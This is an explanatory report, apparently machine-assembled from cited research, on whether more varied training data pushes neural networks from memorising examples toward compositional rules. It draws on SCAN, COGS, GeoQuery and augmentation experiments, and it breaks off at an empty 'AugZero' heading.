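# Why more diverse training patterns may push models from memorisation toward compositional solutions

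## What is the difference between memorising examples and learning a compositional rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Each training example pairs an input with its correct output, and training gradually changes the weights so that the network's outputs get closer to the correct ones. The network can do this by memorising each example separately or by learning a compositional rule, which builds answers from reusable parts. A person who knows what "twice" means, for example, can apply it to a verb they learned that morning. Both solutions can work equally well on the training examples, so the difference shows only on new inputs. There, a network that learned the rule may get almost every answer right, while one that memorised the examples may get almost every answer wrong.

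The variety of the training data may influence whether a network memorises examples or learns a compositional rule. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, argued that more varied patterns make examples harder to store without making the rule much harder to learn, so training should come to favour the rule.

The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples, and training aims to reduce it. A held-out test measures accuracy on examples not used in training. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so training has to balance fitting the examples more closely against keeping the weights small.

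### Two routes to "walk left twice"

Zhou and colleagues use the term surface memorisation for when a network fits the training data by storing a separate link from each input to its output, without learning how the output is put together. They call the alternative compositional understanding. This report calls it a compositional rule, meaning a solution that computes the answer from the meanings of the parts and the way they combine.

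*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial command language, to test whether a model has memorised examples or learned a compositional rule. The task is to translate commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, the correct translation of "walk left twice" is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, where LTURN is a turn to the left.

A network that memorises holds the whole command next to the whole action sequence, and that is all there is to it. A network with the rule gets there in steps:

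- "walk" means WALK.
- "left" after a verb puts a left turn before the action, so "walk left" means LTURN WALK.
- "twice" repeats the meaning of the phrase before it, so "walk left twice" means LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.

If the command was among the training examples, both networks get it right. They can also get every other training command right, so both can reach 100% training accuracy.

Suppose the training data contained "look", "look left" and many commands with "twice", but never "look left twice". The rule gives LTURN LOOK LTURN LOOK with no further learning. A pure store has no entry for this command, so its output is at best a guess based on similar stored commands.

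Getting such cases right is compositional generalisation: correct answers on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the condition down exactly. Let P be the set of primitives (the basic units of the task, such as the verb "jump"), R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations, each one a rule together with the primitives it applies to. A fair test then needs three things:

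- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅ (no test combination occurs in training)
- P_test ⊆ P_train (every primitive in the test occurs in training)
- R_test ⊆ R_train (so does every rule)

Without the last two conditions, a failure would be hard to interpret, because a network that fails on a word missing from its training data may fail only because it never learned that word.

### SCAN and the missing "jump"

SCAN has 13 input words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. A short grammar generates all the commands, so experimenters can choose exactly what to leave out of training.

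Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on it from scratch. These networks read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. They generalised very well on an ordinary held-out test. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Accuracy on the held-out commands was still about 93% when training covered only 4% of the commands.

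The Jump split is harder. The training data contains "jump" only as a command on its own, along with every simple and composed command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test consists of the composed commands with "jump". The network that had done best overall scored 0.08%, despite fitting more than 99.5% of its training data, and the best result from any of the 180 designs was 1.2%. Lack of practice with the word can't explain these scores, because Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command "jump" until it made up roughly a tenth of all training presentations. On another split, which held back every command that needs more than 22 actions, the best network reached 20.8%.

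The network did poorly on the Jump split partly because of how it represented the word "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the network's vectors for different commands, using a similarity measure on which 1 means the same direction. The nearest neighbours of "run" were two other verbs, "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over to "jump".

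Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, conceded that this looks more like difficulty learning a new word quickly than a failure of composition in the strict sense. They designed a test with no new words. The SCAN phrase "walk around right" means turning right and walking, four times. When only "jump around right" was missing from training, the network scored 98.43% on it. When every "[verb] around right" command was missing, accuracy fell to 2.46%, although the training data contained many commands with "around left" and with plain "right".

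Loula and colleagues then put the missing template back in stages. Starting from none, they added 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 commands that used "around right" with one verb, and tested the network on "jump around right". Accuracy rose gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 added commands and peaking at 512. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases instead of piecing together the general rule. The gradual rise is probably weaker evidence for this than the need for any added commands at all. Averaging over five training runs could hide a sharper switch within each run, but a learner that already had the rules for "around" and "right" should have needed no added commands. Lake and Baroni had found a similar gradual rise on the Jump split, where 8 composed "jump" commands in training brought accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and 32 brought it to 88.4%.

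### COGS: new pairings and new structures

SCAN covers only a sliver of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a richer task of that name, which translates sentences into logical forms. A logical form spells out who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" it is:

*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". The formula means that there is a hedgehog (word 1) and a particular cake (word 4), and in the eating event (word 2) the hedgehog is the doer and the cake is the thing eaten.

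The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap. Most require lexical generalisation, which means understanding a word in a familiar position where that word has not appeared before. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The rest require structural generalisation, which means understanding a phrase structure in a new position, or clauses nested more deeply than any in training. For instance, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, and the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the same kind of phrase is the subject.

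Kim and Linzen trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on COGS alone. All the models were small, with around 10 million weights. They scored 96–99% on an ordinary held-out test but 16–35% on the gaps, with accuracy at or near zero on the structural cases. Results also varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples.

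### The capacity to memorise is real

Neural networks of sensible size can memorise a large data set item by item. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image classifiers on images whose correct labels had been replaced with random ones. With no rule to find, the classifiers could fit the data only by storing it.

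The networks fitted even random labels. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained on random labels reached 100% accuracy in training but 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. With weight decay switched on, one of the CIFAR10 networks failed to fit random labels, but others still fitted them perfectly.

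A network with room to memorise can still generalise when the labels make sense. Neither capacity nor training data alone determines which solution training finds. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 recurrent networks of the same design on the same tasks. Each basic task was an arbitrary table that turned one three-bit string into another, and each composed task applied two tables in a row. The researchers withheld two input strings from every composed task. Most of the networks mastered the training data, but only about 2% got more than 80% of the withheld cases right. Networks of this design could implement the compositional solution, since the researchers had separately trained one to do so by supervising its internal states directly. Under ordinary training, which networks found that solution seemed to depend on chance factors such as the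 order in which the tasks appeared.

### Mixed behaviour, and the models of 2026

Pure memorisation and a pure rule are two ends of a range. Zhou and colleagues write that a real model's behaviour is often "a complicated combination depending on the inputs". Loula's network, for example, could transfer "around right" from one verb to another almost perfectly once it had about 1,100 commands with a single verb, which no lookup table could do. But it could not combine the two words to produce "around right" in the first place.

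Lake and Baroni's networks scored about 90% on a variant of the Jump split that used "turn left" as the isolated command. One typical network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one.

More recent small networks show the same patchiness at a higher level. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, studied networks trained on a long series of miniature grammars so that they could learn a new one from a few examples. A Transformer trained this way scored 95.2% on the standard benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as inputs grew from two words to eight, all lengths that occurred in training. It also failed on a two-rule chain even though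 it answered both halves correctly.

The failures reported in 2018 occurred in small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task, and they do not describe the large language models of 2026. Even for small networks, later results were better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reported that well-tuned networks did generalise on SCAN to some degree, and *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) lists many later methods that achieved near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS by adding training data or changing the architecture. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) contrasts the largest models, which are increasingly competent even on tasks absent from their training data, with small Transformers trained on small diagnostic sets, which still fail on new structures.

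Mid-sized models with general pretraining on text fall between the two, and their results are uneven. Fu and Liu took two such models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and trained them further on each benchmark. The models scored 81–84% on COGS, compared with 35% at best for Kim and Linzen's networks. On SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, they scored 12–23%, roughly the same as the best recurrent network in 2018.

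## How does the cost argument work?

Both solutions can fit the training data, so Zhou and colleagues compare how difficult each one is to reach. They take the difficulty of memorising to be proportional to the summed complexity of all the unique training examples, since each one is another input-output pair to store. The difficulty of learning the correct rule stays roughly the same as new examples are added, because the rule already gives the right answers to them. As the training data becomes more varied, memorising therefore gets harder much faster than learning the rule, and training should come to favour the rule.

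For a training set S in which example x has complexity c(x), the argument comes to this:

- difficulty of memorising ∝ Σ c(x), summed over the unique examples in S
- difficulty of the rule ≈ constant

An illustration in the paper shows a lookup table growing from ten rows to 99,999 as verbs such as "sprint" and "jog" are added to the data, while the diagram of the rule stays the same size. Zhou and colleagues assume the proportionality rather than derive it. Their experiments measure accuracy on new inputs, which tests the argument's prediction but does not directly measure the difficulty.

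### Storing more and repeating less

Zhou and colleagues' second hypothesis is about how often a network sees each example. They distinguish a training set's pattern complexity (how many distinct verbs, structures and lengths it has) from its scale complexity (how many different examples it has). More patterns make the examples harder to store. Adding examples should also make memorising harder, because each one is repeated less often in a training run of fixed length.

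The drop in repetition can be large. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks for 50,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or 6.4 million presentations in total. SCAN's Jump split has 14,670 training commands, so each command would appear about 436 times. With a training set twenty times as large, each would appear about 22 times.

Longer training would make up for the reduced repetition of each command, but not for the increased storage that memorisation requires. If the run on the larger set were twenty times as long, each command would recur as often as before, but a network that memorised would still have to store twenty times as many commands.

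The two hypotheses are harder to separate in practice. The first sums over unique examples, so a thousand new commands with familiar verbs add about as much to the sum as a thousand with new verbs. Variety matters to the sum mainly because it allows more different examples. Four verbs in 20 sentence patterns give only 80 sentences, and each further verb makes 20 more possible. Zhou and colleagues note that the two kinds of complexity usually rise together, and that they could not enlarge their own data sets without adding new primitives or changing the original examples.

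### A worked example in bits

The argument is easier to check with numbers. One way to put a number on the cost of a solution is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose that:

- the language has 20 sentence patterns, such as "[verb] left twice", and p verbs, and the training data contains every verb in every pattern;
- each output has 6 symbols, and each symbol takes 6 bits;
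- the rule for one pattern takes 60 bits;
- the dictionary entry that links a verb to its action takes 6 bits;
- the inputs cost nothing, because both solutions go through the sentences in an agreed order.

The lookup table stores 20p outputs of 36 bits each. The rule needs 20 pattern rules and p dictionary entries:

- lookup table: 20 × p × 6 × 6 = 720p bits
- rule: 20 × 60 + 6p = 1,200 + 6p bits

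| Verbs (p) | Lookup table (bits) | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 1,206 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 1,212 |
| 4 | 2,880 | 1,224 |
| 80 | 57,600 | 1,680 |

The costs are equal when 720p = 1,200 + 6p, which gives p ≈ 1.68. With one verb the lookup table is cheaper, because there is nothing to reuse. From two verbs on, the rule is cheaper, and with 80 verbs the lookup table costs about 34 times as much. (Strictly, 6 bits can name only 64 symbols, so 80 verbs need 7 bits per symbol. That raises the two costs to 67,200 and 1,760 bits and leaves the comparison much the same.)

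The number of bits needed for the rule is only roughly constant. It rises by 37% between 4 verbs and 80, because the network still has to learn what each new verb means. Over the same range, the number needed for the lookup table rises twentyfold, because the table has a separate entry for each combination of verb and pattern. Each new verb adds 720 bits to the table but only 6 to the rule, which stores verbs and patterns separately.

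Adding sentence patterns has a different effect from adding verbs. Each new pattern adds 36 bits per verb to the lookup table and 60 bits in total to the rule. Extra patterns therefore favour the lookup table when there is only one verb. With 80 verbs, each new pattern adds 2,880 bits to the table and still only 60 to the rule. By this measure, more varied structures favour the rule only when several verbs share them.

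The crossover point depends heavily on how many bits a pattern rule is assumed to need. At 600 bits per pattern instead of 60, the rule would not become the shorter option until there were 17 verbs. Whatever numbers are chosen, one bit count multiplies and the other adds. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) makes the same comparison in general form. An arbitrary code needs a separate string for every training example, and each string takes its length times log₂ of the alphabet size in bits, while a compositional code needs strings only for the factors that generate the examples.

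Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, make the argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They consider objects with m features, such as colour and shape, each with v possible values, and codes that give every object its own string of m symbols. There are (v^m)! such codes. Only m! × (v!)^m of them are compositional, meaning that each position in the string represents one feature and each symbol in that position represents one value of that feature. The features can be assigned to positions in m! ways, and the values of each feature can be assigned to symbols in v! ways.

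Picking out one code from K possibilities takes about log₂ K bits. With two features of ten values each, an arbitrary code takes 525 bits and a compositional one takes 45. Adding a third feature raises these to about 8,529 and 68. The gap is small when there is little to combine. For two colours and two shapes, Ren and colleagues wrote out a compositional code in 43 characters and an arbitrary one in 56. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result and adds that a mapping which follows some shared rules has an intermediate complexity.

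This mathematics compares orderly codes with arbitrary ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues compare two ways of fitting the same orderly data. The shortest program for SCAN is the rule, however a network stores the commands. A lookup table is longer because it writes out orderly data as if the data were arbitrary. The mathematics accounts for this difference in length, but it gives no reason to think that training finds the shorter solution.

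### Why four verbs were not enough

SCAN's Jump split is a problem for this simple form of the argument. SCAN has four verbs that behave alike ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"). With four verbs in the worked example, the rule already takes less than half as many bits as the lookup table, and it would still take fewer even if each pattern rule took 142 bits. Yet the best of Lake and Baroni's networks scored 1.2% on new "jump" commands.

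When Lake and Baroni used "turn left" as the isolated command instead, the networks scored about 90%, even though the grammar was the same and the full rule was just as long. They attribute this to the action LTURN appearing in many other training outputs, such as the one for "walk left", while JUMP appears only as the output of the bare command. Those extra appearances greatly improved the networks' scores without changing the length of the rule, so the length of the shortest program can't be the cost that decides what a network learns.

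There is a further gap in the argument, which would remain even if training did find the shortest program. A lookup table and the full rule are not the only solutions that fit the Jump split. A network could also learn a partial rule, which covers the three verbs that appear in longer commands and has a separate entry for "jump". In the worked example, with three verbs in all 20 patterns and "jump" only on its own, the costs are:

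| Solution | Cost (bits) | Output for "jump twice" |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 3 × 720 + 6 = 2,166 | None stored |
| Full rule | 1,200 + 4 × 6 = 1,224 | JUMP JUMP |
| Partial rule | 1,200 + 3 × 6 + 6 = 1,224 | Undefined |

The partial rule needs perhaps 2 more bits to mark which of the four words is the exception. Otherwise the two rules take the same number of bits and fit the training data equally well, but they give different outputs for every test command.

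The partial rule is also a reasonable reading of the data. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) points out that a learner could fairly conclude that "jump" has a different distribution from the other verbs. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) likewise argues that it would not be irrational to treat "jump twice" as an invalid sentence. Real languages contain words with restricted distributions. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child", so a learner who assumed that "asleep" can go everywhere "happy" can would be wrong.

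Lake and Baroni's results contain slight evidence of a partial rule. In the run they examined most closely, the network got only two composed "jump" commands right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a bare "jump" joined to another command by "and", as one would expect if the network had stored "jump" as a complete command. The evidence is thin, since the same network failed on other commands of the same form.

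Adding verbs makes the lookup table much longer than either rule, but the partial rule remains almost as short as the full rule. With 79 verbs in every pattern and "jump" still on its own, the lookup table takes 56,886 bits, the full rule takes 1,680, and the partial rule takes about 7 more than the full rule. If extra verbs do improve accuracy on "jump", the growing length of the lookup table can't be the whole reason.

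Two other explanations seem plausible. First, a network trained on three verbs may have learned a partly separate solution for each verb rather than one rule for all three. Separate solutions take more storage as verbs are added. Second, extra verbs may supply evidence, which would matter even if storage were unlimited. If 79 out of 79 other verbs appear both alone and in longer commands, it becomes more likely that a word that appears alone can be combined too.

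### What cost means for a network

Zhou and colleagues refer to the "difficulty" of reaching a given training loss without specifying a unit. Other researchers have measured it by the size of the weights, description length or training time.

Weight size is the most direct of these when training uses weight decay. A solution does well on this measure if it can give confident answers with small weights.

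Measuring description length with a particular network is more informative than the hand count above. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) did this with prequential coding in *What they do when in doubt*. In this method, a sender has all the inputs and outputs, a receiver has only the inputs, and both start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training outputs, and both networks train on them. Each further output y for an input x then has a code length of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the current network gives to y. Both networks retrain with each new example included before the next output is sent. Outputs that a network predicts easily, or quickly learns to predict, have a short total code.

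They applied this to a miniature task with 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol. The word "thrice" means that the output should appear three times. The training data contained all 40 symbols alone, and 6, 24 or 36 of them with "thrice". The researchers then compared the code length for applying "thrice" correctly to the remaining symbols with the code length for ignoring it there. They measured length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

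For a convolutional network, which processes its input through a sliding window, ignoring "thrice" took fewer nats than the correct rule with 6 composed examples (30 against 132). As the cost argument predicts, the correct rule took fewer with 24 examples (14 against 85) and with 36 (1.4 against 50). But for a Transformer, ignoring "thrice" still took far fewer nats with 36 examples (6 against 148). When Kharitonov and Chaabouni lengthened the vectors for the Transformer's symbols from 16 numbers to 256, the correct rule took fewer (71 against 108). The data and the rules were the same in all the cases with 36 examples, so the number of nats a rule takes depends on the network as well as on the rule. These were very small networks, trained on at most 76 examples.

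Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured the code length of one version of the partial rule on SCAN's Jump split. Under this version, every command containing "jump" produces the single action JUMP. The full rule had the shorter code in every network they tried. For the Transformer, the full rule took about 7,300 nats and the partial rule about 23,700. For a recurrent network without attention, the figures were about 8,300 and 45,000. Yet both networks got almost none of the new commands right. They concluded that a preference for this kind of memorising does not explain the failure on SCAN.

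That conclusion is probably right about the specific alternative they tested, but it does not rule out other partial rules. The networks did not follow that alternative either, so they must have been doing something else. A short code is also compatible with zero accuracy, because code length gives credit for nearly right answers and accumulates while the network learns from the test commands in blocks of 1,024.

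Training time, the third measure, is the number of steps a network takes to fit its data. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) compares networks that start with large weights, which tend to memorise, with networks that start with small weights, which tend to find rules. The experiment varied how many groups of training examples broke the compositional rule. The memorising networks took about the same number of steps however many groups broke the rule, while the rule-finding networks took more steps when more groups did. This makes sense, since an irregular example is no harder to memorise than a regular one. But the experiment changed how regular the data was, so it does not show whether more varied data that follows the rule slows memorisation.

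Which solution demands less of a model can depend on what is measured. A lookup table might need large weights and still take fewer steps to learn than the rule. The two hypotheses of Zhou and colleagues may concern different measures. The claim about storing more patterns fits weight size or description length most naturally, and the claim about repetition fits training time.

### What the argument assumes

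The argument needs five premises, and the examples so far show how each one can fail.

- A rule exists. With the random labels that Zhang and colleagues used, every extra image was just one more item to store.

- New examples obey the rule. Zhou and colleagues accept that composing is not always correct, and mention translation as a case where it can fail. An idiom, for instance, has to be learned whole. In the worked example with 80 verbs, each exception adds about 47 bits to the rule: 36 for the output and 11 to say which of the 1,600 sentences it belongs to. The rule would still be cheaper than the lookup table until about 1,190 sentences broke it. With four verbs and 80 sentences, 39 exceptions would be enough to make the lookup table cheaper. A varied data set can therefore tolerate a larger share of irregular examples, provided that the variety itself is mostly regular.

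- The network can represent the rule, and training can find it. These are separate requirements, and most of the networks that Liška and colleagues trained met only the first.

- Training responds to cost. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer some of the most direct support for this. Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments the images also carried watermarks, which predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did, but only for a network that had memorised each watermark pattern. The networks relied on the digit at first and switched to the watermarks when there was enough data. By the researchers' calculation, a larger stock of watermarks should delay the switch, because there is more to memorise. Across these experiments and others with a misleading colour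 cue, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The result is less independent than it looks, since Marty and colleagues estimated the costs by training networks and recording how quickly they learned. It also comes from image classification, where no one had to combine parts in a new way.

- No wrong solution fits the training data as well at the same or lower cost. The partial rule for "jump" breaks this premise, and extra verbs barely change its cost. What does change it is training data that the partial rule gets wrong. In the worked example, each composed "jump" command added to the training set costs the partial rule at least another 36 bits, for an output it has to store separately, and costs the full rule nothing. This fits the large improvement that Lake and Baroni saw after adding a few dozen such commands, although a clean switch between two rules would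 have been less gradual.

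## What happened when patterns were added to small training sets?

Experiments in 2022 and 2023 found that adding verbs to the training set made networks much better at handling new "jump" commands. This result isn't obvious, because extra verbs hardly change the complexity of the partial rule for "jump". All the experiments used small networks trained from scratch, mostly on SCAN, and the gains were much smaller on less artificial data.

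### More verbs in the same number of examples

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to the Jump split. Each new verb had its own action and followed the same grammar as "walk". "Jump" still appeared only on its own in training, and the test commands stayed the same. To keep the training set at its original size of about 13,200 different examples, they dropped old examples as they added new ones.

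Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both LSTMs and Transformers, and the Transformers came close to 100%. In a harder version, 100 verbs appeared in longer commands and ten words appeared only alone. The best Transformer got 94.5% of the 77,060 test commands right. Moisio and colleagues also kept the amount of data about equal. Their average accuracy over 14 runs was 3% with 10 added verbs and 93% with 90.

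These results don't fit well with the simplest version of the argument that diverse patterns make memorisation take more storage. Patel's networks had as many examples to store with 100 verbs as with three, and they went through the data 150 times in both cases. The larger vocabulary does make each stored symbol longer, since picking one action out of about 103 takes 6.7 bits and picking one out of six takes 2.6. That could make the lookup table up to 2.6 times as long, so storage may explain part of the effect. But this increase is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where every verb appears in every pattern. The evidence provided by the extra verbs, or the added complexity of a separate solution for each verb, probably matters too.

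How the examples are spread over the verbs also matters. Patel and colleagues trained networks on a skewed set in which 10% of the verbs had 500 composed commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. The networks struggled with this set, but 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number, could be enough when every verb had the same number of commands. A new verb seems to help only if it appears in several different commands.

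Two further experiments suggest that the network's difficulty with "jump" is quite specific. In the first, Patel and colleagues kept the number of verbs the same but changed the output for "jump" from JUMP to WALK. A Transformer then scored nearly 100%. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation that the network scored high on "turn left" because it had already seen the output symbol in many longer sequences.

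In the second, they trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and then on the original SCAN data. When all the weights could change in the second stage, the network did very badly on new "jump" commands. When only the input and output layers could change, it did almost perfectly. So the main body of the network already contained a rule that would have worked for "jump", but further training on the narrow data set led to a solution that didn't use it for that word. A tendency to learn solutions that need fewer resources can't alone explain this, because keeping the rule would have needed no extra resources.

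In one recent attempt, changing the training method instead of the data achieved less. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) applied weight decay to a two-layer Transformer during different periods of training on the original Jump split. The network did not reach the compositional solution with any of these timings.

Extra words also help in COGS. Its 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns appear in varied sentences, which may be why networks handle its new words more easily than SCAN's "jump". Patel and colleagues tested this by removing words from COGS while keeping the training set at 2,500 sentences. Accuracy on the test words fell as they removed more of the other words.

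### New verbs made by renaming old ones

Patel's method requires someone who knows the grammar to write new examples. Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, found a way to do it automatically, in two steps:

- Find each input word that always occurs together with a particular output symbol, and never without it. "walk" and WALK are such a pair, but "twice" has no symbol of its own.
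- Make new examples by renaming both members of the pair. "walk left twice" becomes "walk0 left twice", with the output LTURN WALK0 LTURN WALK0.

Adding 15 new words, five for each original one, raised a Transformer's accuracy on the Jump split from 3.49% to 63.65%. Jiang and colleagues explained the gain with an early version of the argument that more diverse patterns are harder to memorise. They also proposed that a network needs to see a word like "around" with enough different words to learn that it is a general operation instead of part of an idiom. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

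Adding more words did not always raise accuracy. With one, two and three new words per original, the Transformer scored 22%, 77% and 78% on the data used to choose the best version of each network, but with four and five it scored 56% and 63%. This drop is hard to interpret because the standard deviation over five runs was between 8 and 17 points. The absolute scores are also slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues chose those versions using a tenth of the original test set.

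The type of network mattered as much as the data. An LSTM trained on the same renamed verbs scored only 3.34% on the Jump split. On the Around Right split, which leaves every "[verb] around right" command out of training, the same method raised the LSTM's score from 10.33% to 97.67%. The useful new words there are presumably directions, because the method can rename "left" and "right" as well as verbs.

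A test with another new word gives some idea of what the Transformer had learned. Jiang and colleagues added the bare command "dax" to the training data and then tested longer commands with it. The Transformer trained on renamed verbs scored 65.35%, about the same as for "jump". GECA, an earlier method, makes new examples by swapping fragments between old ones, so it can put "jump" itself into longer training commands. A network trained that way reached 87% on "jump" but only 6.31% on "dax". Training on renamed verbs had taught the Transformer something that also applied to a new verb.

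The model had not learned the whole rule, though. Jiang and colleagues found that renaming cut outputs with the right structure and the wrong verb from 23.0% to 0.5%, but cut outputs with the wrong structure only from 73.8% to 35.8%. On COGS, renaming raised overall accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1%, while accuracy on phrases in new positions stayed at zero.

### Two, 20 and 200 times the data

Zhou and colleagues extended this work by adding many more altered copies of training examples, a technique called augmentation. At "20 times" augmentation, each word could have up to 20 renamed versions, and each original SCAN example could produce up to 20 new ones. Their main network was a Transformer with three layers to process the input and three to generate the output. They trained it for 50,000 steps regardless of the size of the data set and averaged the results of five runs.

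They also used GeoQuery, a set of 880 human-written questions about US geography, each paired with a formal query, and created new names for places such as Oregon. The question split divides the data in the usual way. The query split is harder because no formal query in the test set appears in training.

| Training data | Jump (%) | Around Right (%) | GeoQuery, query split (%) | GeoQuery, question split (%) |
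|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 64.5 |
| 2 times | 77.4 | 73.0 | 45.9 | 69.1 |
| 20 times | 99.7 | 99.4 | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| 200 times | 99.9 | 99.0 | 45.7 | 65.5 |

The effect on SCAN is clear. On GeoQuery's query split, the largest gain is 5.5 points, about 2.4 times its standard error, so the effect is probably real but small. When the network had to write its answers in the database language SQL, doubling the data lowered the query-split score from 29.7% to 26.1%, while 20-fold augmentation raised it to 33.0%. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding new place names addresses only one of GeoQuery's difficulties. A network can learn to treat state names alike and still fail on questions with an unfamiliar structure.

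The fall in accuracy at 200 times augmentation is within the noise on the query split but looks more solid on the question split, where accuracy dropped 3.6 points from its peak. Zhou and colleagues suspect the fall is related to how often the network sees each name. The fixed number of training steps may also contribute, since 50,000 might be too few for the largest sets. On algorithmic tasks, *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) found that once there was enough data to generalise, larger training sets needed more updates on average to reach the same accuracy on new examples.

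A network with six layers instead of three needed more variety. Its accuracy on the Jump split was 4.1% on the original data and only 31.8% at 2 times augmentation, with a standard deviation of 26 points, but it reached 92.1% at 20 times and 99.9% at 200 times. Patel and colleagues similarly found that wider networks did worse on new "jump" commands and that extra verbs reduced the problem.

This would be expected if greater capacity makes memorising easier, because a larger network would then need more data before the rule became the better option. The Around Right results fit less well. On the original data, the six-layer network scored 52.4% and the three-layer network scored 19.9%. At 20 times augmentation, the six-layer network scored 77.5% and the three-layer network scored 99.4%. The runs varied by more than 20 points in both six-layer conditions, so both comparisons are weak evidence.

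There is also some evidence of what changed inside the networks. Zhou and colleagues measured where the vectors for "jump", "walk", "look" and "run" lay along the direction in which the whole vocabulary varied most. After training on the original data, "jump" was at −0.84 and the other three were between 0.02 and 0.75. After 20-fold augmentation, all four were between 0.41 and 0.75. Patel and colleagues likewise found that "jump" moved closer to the other verbs as they added more verbs. This seems to fit Lake and Baroni's explanation of the original failure, which they blamed partly on "jump" being far from the other verbs. However, the evidence is correlational and does not explain why extra verbs bring the vectors together.

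### Separating variety from quantity

Zhou and colleagues did not measure how hard memorising was, and the number of examples is not a reliable measure of it. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* found that, near the point where networks began to generalise, adding examples could make the whole training set quicker to fit, perhaps because a partly learned rule already covered many of them.

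The main results also mix the effects of more words, more examples and less repetition of each example. To separate the number of words from the number of examples, Zhou and colleagues randomly removed new examples from the data with 20 times augmentation until it was as large as the data with 2 times augmentation. On Around Right, this reduced set gave 96.1% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the less varied 2 times set. Using all of the 20 times data raised accuracy only slightly further, to 99.4%. On GeoQuery's query split, using more names at equal size lowered accuracy from 45.9% to 43.6%, a change that could easily be noise, and using the full data raised it to 47.9%.

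Zhou and colleagues take the SCAN result as evidence for their storage hypothesis. But the two data sets had the same number of examples, and each example came up equally often. Unless the new words make an example much harder to store, the network had about as much to memorise in both cases. The 23-point gain therefore looks more like Patel's result, where variety helped without more examples.

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, separated variety from quantity in another way. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two phrases with "and" or "after". In training, one verb never appeared in one of the two positions, and the test always put it there. They then varied how evenly the verbs were spread over the other position, and measured the spread by its entropy:

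H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of training commands that have verb v in that position. H is 0 bits if the same verb always fills the position and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common.

With 6,000 training examples and a fixed number of steps, accuracy rose with H. The Transformer was close to 100% at 2 bits but did poorly at 1 bit. At any given H, it did about as well with 3,000 examples as with 6,000, even though the larger set doubles the amount to memorise and halves how often each example appears. Within this narrow twofold range, the spread of the verbs mattered far more than either of these quantities from Zhou's hypotheses, but a larger increase in examples might have shown an effect.

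Wold and colleagues also criticise Zhou's design for changing the words and the ways of combining them at the same time. This criticism applies more to the experiments on longer sentences than to the ones with renamed verbs, where the grammar stays the same.

### AugZero

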